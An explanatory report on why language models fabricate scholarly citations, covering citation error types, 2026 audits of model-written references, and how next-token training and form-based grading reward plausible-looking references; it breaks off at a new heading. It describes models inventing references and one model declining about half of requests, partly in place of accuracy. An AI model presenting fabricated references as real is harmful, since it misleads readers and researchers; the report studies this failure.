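# How language model training rewards the form of a citation over its truth

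## What a citation claims, and how a language model is trained

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Well-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on language models. When a user asks for scholarly sources, a language model can write references (the bibliographic entries that give a work's authors, title, venue, year and identifier) to works that don't exist. These entries tend to follow academic conventions closely, and people pass them on. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, lists cases from papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, from US government reports and from consulting work that ended in a refund. Language models produce such references partly because developers train and score them in ways that often reward text that looks right as much as text that is right.

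One such reference comes from a test by two specialists in fertility medicine. In *Utilizing artificial intelligence in academic writing*, Safrai and Orwig (2024) had ChatGPT-4 write a review article on preserving fertility in men and boys, and asked it for 25 references, five at a time. The reference credits "Hormone-based fertility preservation for boys: the role of the testis and potential alternatives" to G. Shetty, M. L. Meistrich and L. I. Lipshultz. It places the article in *Pediatric Blood & Cancer*, volume 55, issue 3, pages 399 to 401, and ends with a DOI, the permanent code that a publisher registers for an article and that a browser can turn into a link.

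The three authors are real researchers in this field. The title suits the topic, but no article has that title. The volume, issue and page numbers are in the usual format, but they can't meaningfully be right or wrong because the article doesn't exist. The DOI contains "pbc", the journal's initials, and leads to a real article on fertility preservation with a different title and different authors. Safrai and Orwig thought the entry could mislead even an expert.

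Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, describe the same pattern in references from four other models, where "every field looks correct in isolation". They found author lists that combined real-sounding surnames from a research area but belonged to no paper, and respectable venues paired with titles that never appeared there.

### Three claims in one citation

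Anyone who cites a work for a sentence claims that the work exists, that the details in the reference are right, and that the work supports the sentence. Readers usually accept these claims without checking them.

A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist, like the Shetty entry. A corrupted citation refers to a real work but gets one or more fields wrong. For example, in the same review, ChatGPT-4 cited a guide to good practice in cross-border reproductive care with the correct title, journal and first two authors, F. Shenfield and G. Pennings. The other four people it listed did not write the guide, though they have written on related subjects, and some of them have worked on other guidelines from the same society.

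An unsupported citation refers to a real work and gets every detail right, but the work does not support the sentence it is cited for. The review states that the second division of meiosis yields four "secondary spermatocytes", when the correct word is "spermatids". If the model had cited a standard account of sperm development for that sentence, with every detail correct, a reader who looked it up would have found that the book exists but contradicts the sentence.

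Whether a sentence is true is a separate question from whether its citation is accurate. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents (2026)* treats a fabricated citation as a failure in its own right, even if the claim is true. In Safrai and Orwig's test, 23 of 27 statements that called for a citation were correct, but only 9 of the 25 references were right in every bibliographic field.

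The line between fabricated and corrupted is partly a convention, and researchers draw it in different places. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, count a work as real if they can find one that matches or nearly matches in both title and authors; a wrong journal is then only an error. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, compare titles alone, so the Shenfield entry would pass as valid. Zhao and colleagues compute a weighted score against the nearest match in two scholarly databases:

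score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each term runs from 0 to 1. An entry that scores 0.85 or more counts as existing, one that scores below 0.60 counts as fabricated, and anything between is unresolved. If an entry's only error is that the year is off by two, it scores exactly 0.85 and counts as existing. If its only error is a wholly wrong author list, it scores 0.80 and counts as unresolved. Both entries are corrupted citations in the sense used here.

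The word "hallucination" is also used inconsistently. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, apply it to any inaccuracy, even a misspelt author name. They count 165 cases in 300 references, 85 of them complete fabrications. *Testing Our Foundations (2026)* uses it only for references that contain demonstrably false information and for which repeated manual searches find no valid record. It does not count an entry that only lacks its venue.

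### What the text alone can show

A reader or a short program can check some properties of a reference from its text alone. These include whether it has authors, a title, a venue and a year, whether those elements follow the order that a citation style requires, and whether the year falls within the range the user asked for.

Correct form is very weak evidence that a cited work exists. Walters and Wilder had two versions of ChatGPT write 84 short papers and found that all 636 references followed American Psychological Association format. Many had small formatting errors, mostly in the capitalization of titles, but real and fabricated references had the same kinds of errors. When Zhao and colleagues told models to cite only work from a given span of years, fewer than 3% of any model's references fell outside the span, but the share that matched real works dropped steeply. *CiteAudit (2026)*,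 a benchmark for tools that detect false references, alters the title, authors or other details of real entries but keeps the BibTeX (a common machine-readable format for references) valid, so that tools cannot identify the false entries by their format.

A well-formed reference can still be false, though some false references can be recognized by mistakes in their form. For example, one of the 100 false references that Ansari collected from NeurIPS papers lists its first author as "Firstname Lastname".

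Checking a citation's three claims requires looking outside the text, and each claim needs a different check. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, set out the sequence for examiners of student dissertations. The examiner first checks that the source exists by following the DOI or searching for the title in an index such as Crossref or Google Scholar. The examiner then compares the authors, year, venue and page numbers with the index's record. Finally, the examiner has to find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the sentence. Ali and Elawady advise doing this last check only for a sample, because it requires judgement rather than a lookup. Zhao and colleagues, like many who study the problem, did not check whether sources supported the sentences citing them.

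The details are the most clear-cut part of a citation. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, point out that publishers' databases hold a correct value for every field, whereas most statements in free text have no such record to check against. But a paper may exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, each with its own legitimate entry.

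No index covers everything, so failing to find a cited paper makes fabrication likely but doesn't prove it. A working link is also weak evidence that the paper exists. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, found 33 DOIs on fabricated references from GPT-4o, and 21 of them led to real but unrelated articles. A journal's own staff are in the best position to settle such a case. The editorial *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence* describes one in which ChatGPT cited a paper in *JMIR Medical Education* that the journal never published, with DOIs that led to other articles from the same publisher.

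Checking a citation against sources outside the text also takes far more work than checking its form. Xu and colleagues needed a team of 16 and about a month to go through 2,530 suspect references by hand. That difference matters to a developer who wants a training signal for an enormous quantity of text.

### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

In this report, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model produces. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and got three different titles, all wrong. Fabricated, corrupted and unsupported citations from a model are all hallucinations. In an unsupported citation, the falsehood is about what the source contains.

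A model can avoid a hallucination by answering correctly or by abstaining, which means declining to answer or stating that it does not know. Asked for Kalai's date of birth, a model with no record of it can reply "I don't know". A model can also partly abstain when giving references, by listing three entries where the user wanted five or by leaving a DOI blank. One of Walters and Wilder's 84 papers came with a note that its entries were "not meant to represent actual sources", which is an unusual kind of abstention. More often, the model fills the list. In the condition with a fixed span of years, Zhao and colleagues asked for five references per question. The small model Llama 3.1 8B gave 5.01 on average, and they could confirm about one in a hundred of these.

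To abstain at the right times, a model needs some measure of how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely the probabilities it gives match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 references a 70% chance of being real, about 70 of them should be real.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being accurate. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster could announce a 30% chance of rain every day and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use the forecasts to tell which days would be wet. OpenAI makes a related point with a question in Māori. A small model with no ability in Māori can answer that it doesn't know, whereas a model with a little ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

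### The stages of training

Developers usually start by training a model to predict raw text and end by choosing a finished model, though they differ in the details and often repeat or mix the steps. At each step, one can ask what signal the model receives and whether a person or program opens the cited source.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models in Seifi and Seyfi's comparison, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model so that the token actually there becomes a little more probable. Training makes "Cancer" more probable after "Pediatric Blood &", and makes whatever punctuation the citation style requires more probable after the volume number. As OpenAI notes, no label marks a statement as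 true or false.

Pretraining does not compare a reference with the paper it cites, though that paper may well be elsewhere in the training text. The model is trained to predict false references in the same way as true ones. Ansari traces one false entry in a NeurIPS paper to the first version of an earlier preprint, and suggests that a model picked it up from there. That is a guess, since the authors could also have copied the entry by hand, but nothing in pretraining would prevent a model from learning it.

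The result is a base model, which continues documents but has not been trained to answer requests. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to do that. People or other models write example answers to a range of requests, and the model learns to imitate them, again token by token. The writer of an example may have opened every source in it, if the developer's instructions required that. But the model is trained only on the finished text, where a checked reference looks the same as an unchecked one.

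With preference feedback, a language model learns from comparisons between answers instead of from examples to imitate. A person, or another language model acting as an automatic judge, compares two answers to the same request. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. A rater can check a reference before choosing, but training proceeds the same way if they don't, and a reward model in its basic form scores the text without looking anything up.

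The habits of academics give some reason to doubt that raters often check references. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 76.7% of those who review papers said that they do not check references thoroughly, though paid raters may behave differently. Seifi and Seyfi partly attribute fabricated references to this stage of training, which they say favours confident and complete answers. But they tested finished products, so their data cannot separate the effects of different training stages.

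In reinforcement learning against automatic checkers, a program replaces the rater. It tests each answer the model produces and rewards the model if the answer passes. This suits tasks with a definite test, such as a sum with a known result or computer code that must run. When the answer includes references, a program that only counts them and checks their format rewards form alone. If the program looks them up in an index, it checks them against an outside record, but not against the papers themselves.

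The software that Zhao and colleagues wrote for their study suggests how well a lookup of this kind could work, although they used it to measure models, not to train them. In a comparison with human judgement on 100 references, the software was right about 31 of the 32 it labelled as existing. It was much less informative about the 35 it labelled as unresolved, 16 of which were fabricated. A developer who used such a program for training would have to decide what reward to give an unresolved reference.

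In the last step, developers choose between candidate models by comparing their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule. No single answer changes the model at this stage, but developers use the scores to decide which version to keep. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the scores also influence earlier decisions about data, architecture and algorithms. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. On an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark, the grader compares the answer with a key, so a reference included with the answer does not affect the score, whether or not the cited work exists.

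## What audits of model-written references have found

In the first week of April 2023, Walters and Wilder collected 84 short papers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. Each model wrote on the same 42 topics, which were typical of American first-year composition courses, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the health effects of e-cigarettes. Each prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. Walters and Wilder searched for all 636 references in Google Scholar, PubMed, WorldCat and other catalogues, and browsed the journal issue in which an article should have appeared before calling it fabricated. They found that 55% of the 222 works GPT-3.5 cited did not exist, compared with 18% of the 414 works GPT-4 cited.

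The improvement was largest for journal articles, where the fabricated share fell from 73% with GPT-3.5 to 18% with GPT-4. There was no improvement for book chapters. With each model, 70% of the chapters cited did not exist, though there were only 33 chapters in all. Among references to real works, 43% of those from GPT-3.5 and 24% of those from GPT-4 had at least one wrong field, most often the year, volume, issue or pages.

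Both models are long out of date. Three larger audits from 2026 cover newer models, and the share of references they found to be false ranges from about one in ten to nearly all.

### The 2026 audits

In *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. Each prompt named an area and a representative paper, and demanded exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in JSON, a data format with labelled fields. The researchers extracted 331,809 references from 22,800 prompts. Their software searched for each title in a computer science bibliography, then in Google Scholar, then on the open web. It accepted a reference if it found a real title more than 90% similar, which allows for a difference of a word or two in a long title. Just over half of the references failed, with failure rates ranging from 14.23% for DeepSeek's model to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The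 researchers checked 400 of the failures by hand and agreed with the software on 392.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten small and mid-sized commercial models on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. Naser checked 69,557 references against three scholarly databases and scored each reference out of 100, with 60 points for a matching title, 20 for matching authors and 20 for a matching year. A reference needed 80 points to count as real, and 11.4% of the references from GPT-5-mini fell short, as did 56.8% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5.

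In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers. They asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply the missing reference in full, with a DOI or a PubMed identifier (a paper's number in the main index of biomedical literature). The models had no web search. The researchers looked up every title the models gave in four indexes and reviewed each near match by hand.

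Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find. Another 30.9% counted as verifiable, meaning that the paper exists and an identifier in the reference leads to it. In 12.0% the paper was real but no identifier led to it, and in 1.7% the model declined. Fabrication ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model from Mistral. For the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated and 31.8% were right in every field that the researchers checked. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of fully correct responses among the 26 models, at 54.6%.

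In 50 of the 69 passages in this test, the reference that the researchers removed was itself a published fabrication, so there was no original paper for a model to recover. But any real paper would have counted as real, even if it was irrelevant, and adjusting for the mix of passages made no material difference to the results.

### Why the rates differ so much

A model's fabrication rate means little without a description of the test. All three teams tested DeepSeek-V3.1, for example. In *GhostCite*, 14.23% of the model's references failed, compared with 28.9% in Naser's audit. In the biomedical test, only 45.4% of the model's responses were verifiable.

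How often a model fabricates references depends largely on how freely it can choose them. If a user asks for twenty references on computer graphics, the model can fill most of the list with famous papers. To fill a gap in a particular biomedical passage, it needs a paper on a specific point, and few or none may exist. The biomedical prompts also asked for every citation field, including an identifier, and Topaz and colleagues note that rates may differ in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues likewise call their rates a controlled baseline, since researchers seldom ask for thirty references at once.

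The rate of invalid references also varies by field, and two audits found it lowest in research on language processing. *GhostCite* found average rates ranging from 28.80% for research on computation and language to 80.19% for digital libraries. Naser found 26.6% for language processing and artificial intelligence, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser's explanation is that the literature on artificial intelligence is mostly free online and so appears more often in training text, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. This fits the finding that models do better on highly cited papers, though neither audit could inspect the training data.

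*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes two earlier audits in which many model-written references did not exist. In one, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 suggested references for 166 machine-learning papers, and 64% to 68% of the references existed. In the other, GPT-4o produced 274,000 references for 10,000 papers from many disciplines, and 40% to 50% of the references existed.

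A model with a relatively low overall rate of invalid references can still do very badly in one field. In *GhostCite*, Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 21.84% overall but 97.2% in digital libraries. The prompts may explain some of these extremes. Every reference that Grok 4 Fast gave for artificial intelligence was invalid, and the researchers found that the model had assembled most of them from parts of the example papers in the prompt.

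A measured hallucination rate can depend as much on the rule for matching references to real papers as on the choice of model. When Naser lowered the passing score from 80 to 65, the rate for Haiku 4.5 fell from 56.8% to 22.8%, and Kimi K2.5 then had the highest rate of the ten models, at 23.8%. References that scored between 65 and 79 make up 58.3% of those counted as hallucinated in Naser's headline rates, and most of them probably point to real papers. Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini with web search, look up 75 of them, and it found 71. The references counted in the headline rates therefore seem to be largely corrupted citations of real papers, and the lower rates are closer to a rate of fabrication.

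Language models can be unreliable at checking references. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models whether each of 100 references, half of them real, was accurate. Even with search enabled, the models were right only 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Zhao and colleagues could not resolve between 36% and 61% of the references in nearly every condition of their four-model study, so any fabrication rate calculated from their data depends heavily on how one counts the unresolved references.

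### How often models decline

Auditors also have to decide how to count refusals. Topaz and colleagues recorded them separately and found only 409 among the 24,518 responses. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%, both on the grounds that they could not supply reliable bibliographic information. The other 24 models each declined less than 3% of the time, and most never did.

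Opus 4.8 has the lowest fabrication rate in the study, 10.2%, but the total includes prompts it declined, and the low rate is due more to those refusals than to accuracy. When it did give a reference, 21.3% were fabricated, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered. If Opus 4.8 had declined mainly the prompts it would have gotten wrong, it should have fabricated fewer of the references it gave. The two models may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that it declined the wrong prompts.

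Prompts can also make abstention nearly impossible. In *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues told models to return exactly the requested number of references, with "no explanations, no additional text, no apologies". A model that declined would have broken the required format, and its answer would have been left out of the calculation. *GhostCite* therefore measures what models produce when they are required to give references.

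Naser's prompt told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. GPT-5-mini, which had the lowest error rate, returned 3,555 references, while Llama 4 Scout returned 8,952 for the same prompts. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained its newer models to cite only when they are confident. If so, they abstain by writing shorter lists, so counting refusals would not detect it.

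In Naser's control condition, ten models were instructed not to cite any papers, and their 3,030 explanations of the same topics contained no formal references. Naser draws the stronger conclusion that fabrication is a product of the request and not a tendency of the models. The result shows that the models can follow the instruction, but not how often they would add references to an ordinary answer if nobody had mentioned references.

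### Patterns in the errors

Models are much better at formatting references correctly than at citing real works. In *GhostCite*, 90.58% of all answers were valid JSON, but half of the references inside them were invalid. The table gives both figures for seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Answers in valid format (%) | Invalid references (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 97.67 | 14.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100.00 | 21.84 |
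| GPT-5 | 97.90 | 50.92 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 48.75 | 78.64 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99.03 | 79.98 |
| Phi-4 | 93.35 | 87.47 |
| Hunyuan A13B | 62.90 | 94.93 |

UI-TARS and Hunyuan had trouble with both the format and the validity of their references. Every other model in the test kept to the format at least 89% of the time, but among those models a high format score gave almost no indication of whether the references were valid. Grok 4 Fast did better on format than DeepSeek-V3.1, yet its rate of invalid references was more than five times as high.

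Some fields in a reference are much more reliable than others. The journal is usually real even when the article isn't. Only 2% of the fabricated articles that Walters and Wilder found named a journal that did not exist. One would expect this if models best reproduce what appears most often in their training data, because there are far fewer journals than articles and each journal's name recurs in thousands of references. Book chapters fit this explanation too, since book titles recur much less than journal titles and more than half of the fabricated chapters from GPT-3.5 were in books that did not exist either, although that percentage is based on only seven chapters.

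Models get author lists wrong much more often than journals or years. In the biomedical study, the verifiable references had the right journal in 97.1% of cases and the right year in 95.8%, but the right authors in only 51.7%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the model had invented the rest. The study required the correct order and initials but accepted lists shortened with "et al.", so a model could have avoided the error by naming one author followed by "et al."

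Finding a real paper and describing it correctly seem to be partly separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced similar shares of verifiable references (77.6% and 76.6%), but Opus 4.6 listed the correct authors in 78.7% of those, compared with 28.7% for Sonnet 4.5. Models can also attach the wrong identifier to a real paper. One gave the exact title of a study on cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

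The weakness in author lists may depend on the task. Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write reviews on mental health and found a wrong author list in only 14.9% of its references to real works, while 36.2% of the DOIs for journal articles were wrong. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, the same model got the authors wrong in about 70% of its verifiable references. They put papers without a working identifier in a separate category, which explains why bad DOIs were rare among the verifiable references, but not why the author error rates differ so much between the two studies. Perhaps GPT-4o could choose better-known papers for a general review of depression than to fill a gap in a specialist passage.

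False references also tend to name fewer authors. In Naser's data they listed 1.81 on average, against 2.07 for confirmed references, and 5% of them used "et al.", against 22%. Naser trained a small program on such features, taken only from the reference's text. Given a random pair of one confirmed and one failed reference, it ranked them correctly about 88% of the time. This fell to about 67% on references from Kimi K2.5 when the program had not trained on that model's output. The form of a reference therefore gives some statistical evidence of whether the work exists, though a reader would struggle to see it in any one entry.

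Models cite recent work least reliably. In *GhostCite*, the share of invalid references rose from 27.61% for works dated 2000 to 98.75% for works dated 2025. The last figure is partly unavoidable, because the models were released between December 2024 and September 2025 and could have seen few or no papers from 2025. But the share rises steadily across the whole period, starting long before any model's training data ends. Older papers have had more time to gather citations, each of which adds another copy of the reference to the training text.

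In Naser's tests, all ten models had a higher failure rate when asked for recent advances than when asked for the most influential papers. The overall rates were 74.1% and 55.0%. These are hard to reconcile with Naser's finding that 42% of all references failed, since both are higher. Naser also ran prompts in which models chose papers from a list of real ones, and those answers may have lowered the overall rate. If so, the rates for individual models understate how often they go wrong from memory.

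If one asks a model the same question several times, real references tend to come back and false ones tend to change. Xu and colleagues measured this as the share of titles in repeated runs that duplicate another title:

stability = 1 − (number of different titles ÷ total number of references)

For GPT-5, stability was 0.51 among valid references and 0.04 among invalid ones, so it hardly ever invented the same title twice. Titles that several models produce are also more likely to be real. In Naser's audit, 16.5% of the titles that only one model produced matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of those produced by two models and 95.6% of those produced by three or more.

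When models fabricate a reference, they generally seem to make up a new one rather than copy a false one from print. For the 50 passages that had carried a fabricated reference, Topaz and colleagues compared the models' output with the original fabrication. The titles had an average similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers almost never matched.

Larger models make fewer of these errors. Wherever Topaz and colleagues tested models of different sizes from one developer, the smallest gave the lowest share of verifiable references. For Meta's Llama 4, that share was 2.2% in the smaller version and 36.5% in the larger. Newer models are generally better, but not always. The failure rate Naser measured fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 was still slightly worse than Haiku 3.5 under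 the looser matching rule.

### What reaches print

Published papers contain far fewer false references than these tests would suggest, because authors discard or correct some of what a model gives them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. This group, based mainly at Cornell University, did not run the four-model study. Since an unmatched title can still belong to a real work, they used the share of unmatched titles before language models came into wide use as a baseline and counted only the excess over it, rather than labelling individual references as hallucinated.

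By August 2025 the excess stood at 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, a server for social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained an estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. In most of the affected papers, only a small proportion of the references were hallucinated. Journals caught few of them. In a set of biology preprints, 85.3% of the unmatched references were still there in the published versions.

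An audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz, found a much smaller number. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the team identified 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in PubMed Central, spread over 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which left out more than 28 million. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so many fabrications were probably among the references the team left out. The team also estimated how many of its detections were correct, but not how many fabrications it had missed.

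Neither audit can separate how often models invent references from how carefully people check them. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI tools admitted that they had cited papers a tool suggested and that they had not read. People also produce false references unaided. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 conference papers and found invalid references in 0.76% to 0.98% of papers each year from 2020 to 2024, a period that begins well before ChatGPT was released, and in 1.61% in 2025. The most common invalid reference, which appeared in 16 papers, gave the wrong title for AugMix, a real article on image recognition. They traced the error to the "cite" button on a conference website, which supplied the wrong title.

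## How next-word prediction learns the form of a reference

During pretraining, developers measure a model's errors with the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens, the formula is:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gave it based on the preceding tokens, and the sum runs over all T positions. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 99% adds 0.01 to the sum, and one given 1% adds 4.6. Pretraining adjusts the model to lower this loss. Every token has the same weight, whether it is a comma or an author's surname.

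The chain rule of probability turns these predictions into a probability for a whole reference:

p(reference) = p(first token) × p(second token | first token) × p(third token | first two tokens) × …

Each factor also depends on the text before the reference. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the total loss on a reference is the sum of the losses on its tokens, and none of those losses depends on whether the cited work exists.

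### A reference, token by token

OpenAI's paper on hallucination cites "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" by Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh S. Vempala. The entry places it in the proceedings of the 56th ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing, held in Vancouver in 2024, and gives the pages as 160 to 171 and the DOI as 10.1145/3618260.3649777.

A model can predict much of this entry without having learned anything about the paper. The citation style determines the full stop after the authors' names, the position of the year, the word "In" before the proceedings and the dash between the page numbers. Styles that shorten long author lists also determine where "et al." goes.

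Other parts follow from patterns that many works share. The symposium takes place every year, so 2024 goes with "56th" and 2025 with "57th", and a model could work out the right number for a year it had never seen. Every paper from the 2024 meeting has Vancouver in its entry. The DOI begins with 10.1145 because the publisher is ACM, and 3618260 identifies the volume.

The other details are specific to this paper: its two authors, the words "Must Hallucinate" at the end of its title, its first page number, 160, and the final digits of its DOI, 3649777. A model can learn them only from text that mentions the paper, but it can learn from other recent ACM references that a DOI of this kind ends in a full stop and seven digits.

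Within a single reference, the loss counts form and particulars equally. Suppose a reference has 60 tokens, and a partly trained model gives a probability of 99% to each of 40 conventional tokens and 10% to each of 20 particular ones. The conventional tokens add 0.4 to the loss and the particular ones add 46, so nearly all the room for improvement is in the particulars. But every reference in the training text helps the model learn where commas go, while only copies of this reference help it learn that the paper starts on page 160. A model therefore learns the form early and thoroughly, but learns a work's particulars only if the text repeats them often enough.

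### Counting the well-formed references

Many false references can fit the correct form. Suppose a research area has 40 plausible authors, 30 titles, 10 venues and 10 years, each work has one author, and different works can share a title. This allows 40 × 30 × 10 × 10 = 120,000 well-formed references. If 200 of them match real works and a model picks the author, title, venue and year independently, with equal odds for every option, it produces a reference to a real work once in 600 attempts on average.

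A language model does better than this because each token it writes depends on the earlier ones. If it learns that each title occurs in only two of the venues, 24,000 combinations remain, including all 200 real works, so one in 120 is real. If it also learns that each author has used only three of the titles, 2,400 combinations remain and one in 12 is real. If it then learns that each author published in only five of the ten years, 1,200 remain and one in six is real, so five out of six of its references are still false even though it has all these pairings right.

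A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a model's references are real. If a model spreads its probability evenly over the combinations it has not ruled out, its total loss on a real reference is the natural logarithm of the number of those combinations. That is 11.7 for 120,000 combinations, 7.1 for 1,200, and 5.3 for the 200 real works alone. Learning the pairings, which reduces the combinations from 120,000 to 1,200, achieves 72% of the possible reduction in loss, but most of the model's references are still fabricated.

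These numbers are not estimates for real models. Real titles have far more than 30 possible forms, which makes the right one harder to predict, but models also memorize many works.

The Shetty entry is a real example of a reference whose fields fit together but match no existing work. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) traces the parts of another, for an article on customer data that GPT-4.1 invented. The journal exists, the title begins like a real paper's, and two of the four authors' surnames come from a different real study.

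Randomness in word choice does not explain such errors. Chatbots usually choose somewhat randomly among likely tokens, but Zhao and colleagues turned this randomness off, so their four models always took the most probable token. Even so, no model in any condition had more than 47.5% of its references confirmed. If several false continuations are about as probable as the true one, the most probable one will often be false.

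### Patterns first, facts later

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked the order in which a small model learned patterns and facts. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, including birthplace, university and employer. They measured the loss only on the attributes. They tested the model on sentence patterns it had not seen with that person's name, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorized sentence.

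The model first learned how common each value was in the whole population. Its loss then stayed for a while at the level an ideal model would reach using only these frequencies, with no information about any individual. This corresponds to the loss of 11.7 in the toy example. The model began to connect particular values with particular names only after this plateau. During the plateau, it could complete a sentence about someone's education with a real university, much as a model can complete a reference with a real journal without any record of the article.

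The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, but the model was slowest to learn about the people who appeared least. If references work the same way, a model can learn a field's famous papers long before the obscure ones, which it may never learn.

The model also became confidently wrong about people outside its training data as soon as it started to learn facts about the people in it. Before that, its predictions for unknown people had matched the frequencies in the population. It remained less confident about unknown people than about known ones. Fabricated references may therefore be partly a side effect of learning real ones, and not only a sign of incomplete learning.

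The comparison with references is limited because the model had only 44 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and each biography included a unique name that the model could connect with the facts. A request for five papers on e-cigarettes includes no such name.

### The pull of the reference list

A model also learns what usually comes next in a given kind of document. In a published paper, a reference is followed by another reference or the end of the list. Scholars who can't remember who wrote a paper look it up or leave it out, so published lists hardly ever contain an admission of ignorance. A prompt that sets up a reference list therefore makes the model very unlikely to produce one. Once the model has written an author's name, it is even less likely to admit ignorance, because training text rarely breaks off in the middle of an entry.

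Some drafts contain notes such as "reference needed". These notes mark gaps in the writer's knowledge, so a model that imitated them perfectly would put them where writers tend to have gaps, which may not be where the model has them.

Training applies the same loss to documents whose references serve very different purposes. A reference in a scholarly paper should lead the reader to the work. The footnotes in Susanna Clarke's novel *Jonathan Strange & Mr Norrell* cite invented books of magic, and they only need to sound like scholarship. A "Firstname Lastname" entry like the one Ansari found would be fine in a template for conference papers, where it only needs to show the author what to replace. A model can often infer from the context which kind of document it is continuing, but the loss rewards predicting the right next token in all three, regardless of the standard each reference has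 to meet.

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, tested how models continue a list when they run out of facts. They gave each model an opening such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by the number 1, although the rings have only five. The main comparison used Pythia, a family of base models in eight sizes, all trained on the same data. The smaller models mostly repeated items they had already given, while the larger ones gave more correct items and also invented more. As pretraining progressed, one Pythia model also went from mostly repeating items to giving more correct and more invented ones. Within a single list, the largest model almost always gave correct items first, then invented ones, then repetitions.

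Ivgi and colleagues also asked for lists about subjects that do not exist, such as the manga drawn by a made-up artist. No Pythia model ever abstained. Invented answers accounted for about 15% of the output of models with fewer than a billion parameters and more than 30% for larger ones.

Asking for 25 items when only five exist almost forces a model to make errors. But even when the prompt didn't specify how many items to list, the average number of invented items rose with model size, from 2.9 to 6.2.

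The conventions of lists seem to be only part of the reason models invent items. To test whether models would stop inventing items after seeing lists that end in time, Ivgi and colleagues started the prompt with three short lists, each of which switched to a new topic when the facts ran out. Llama 2 and Llama 3 then often changed the topic too, which suggests that convention matters. But Pythia and another family, OLMo, abstained only slightly more than before and still invented more than seven items on average. When the researchers told models fine-tuned to follow instructions to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all of them invented more items than they had without that request.

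### Stricter requests

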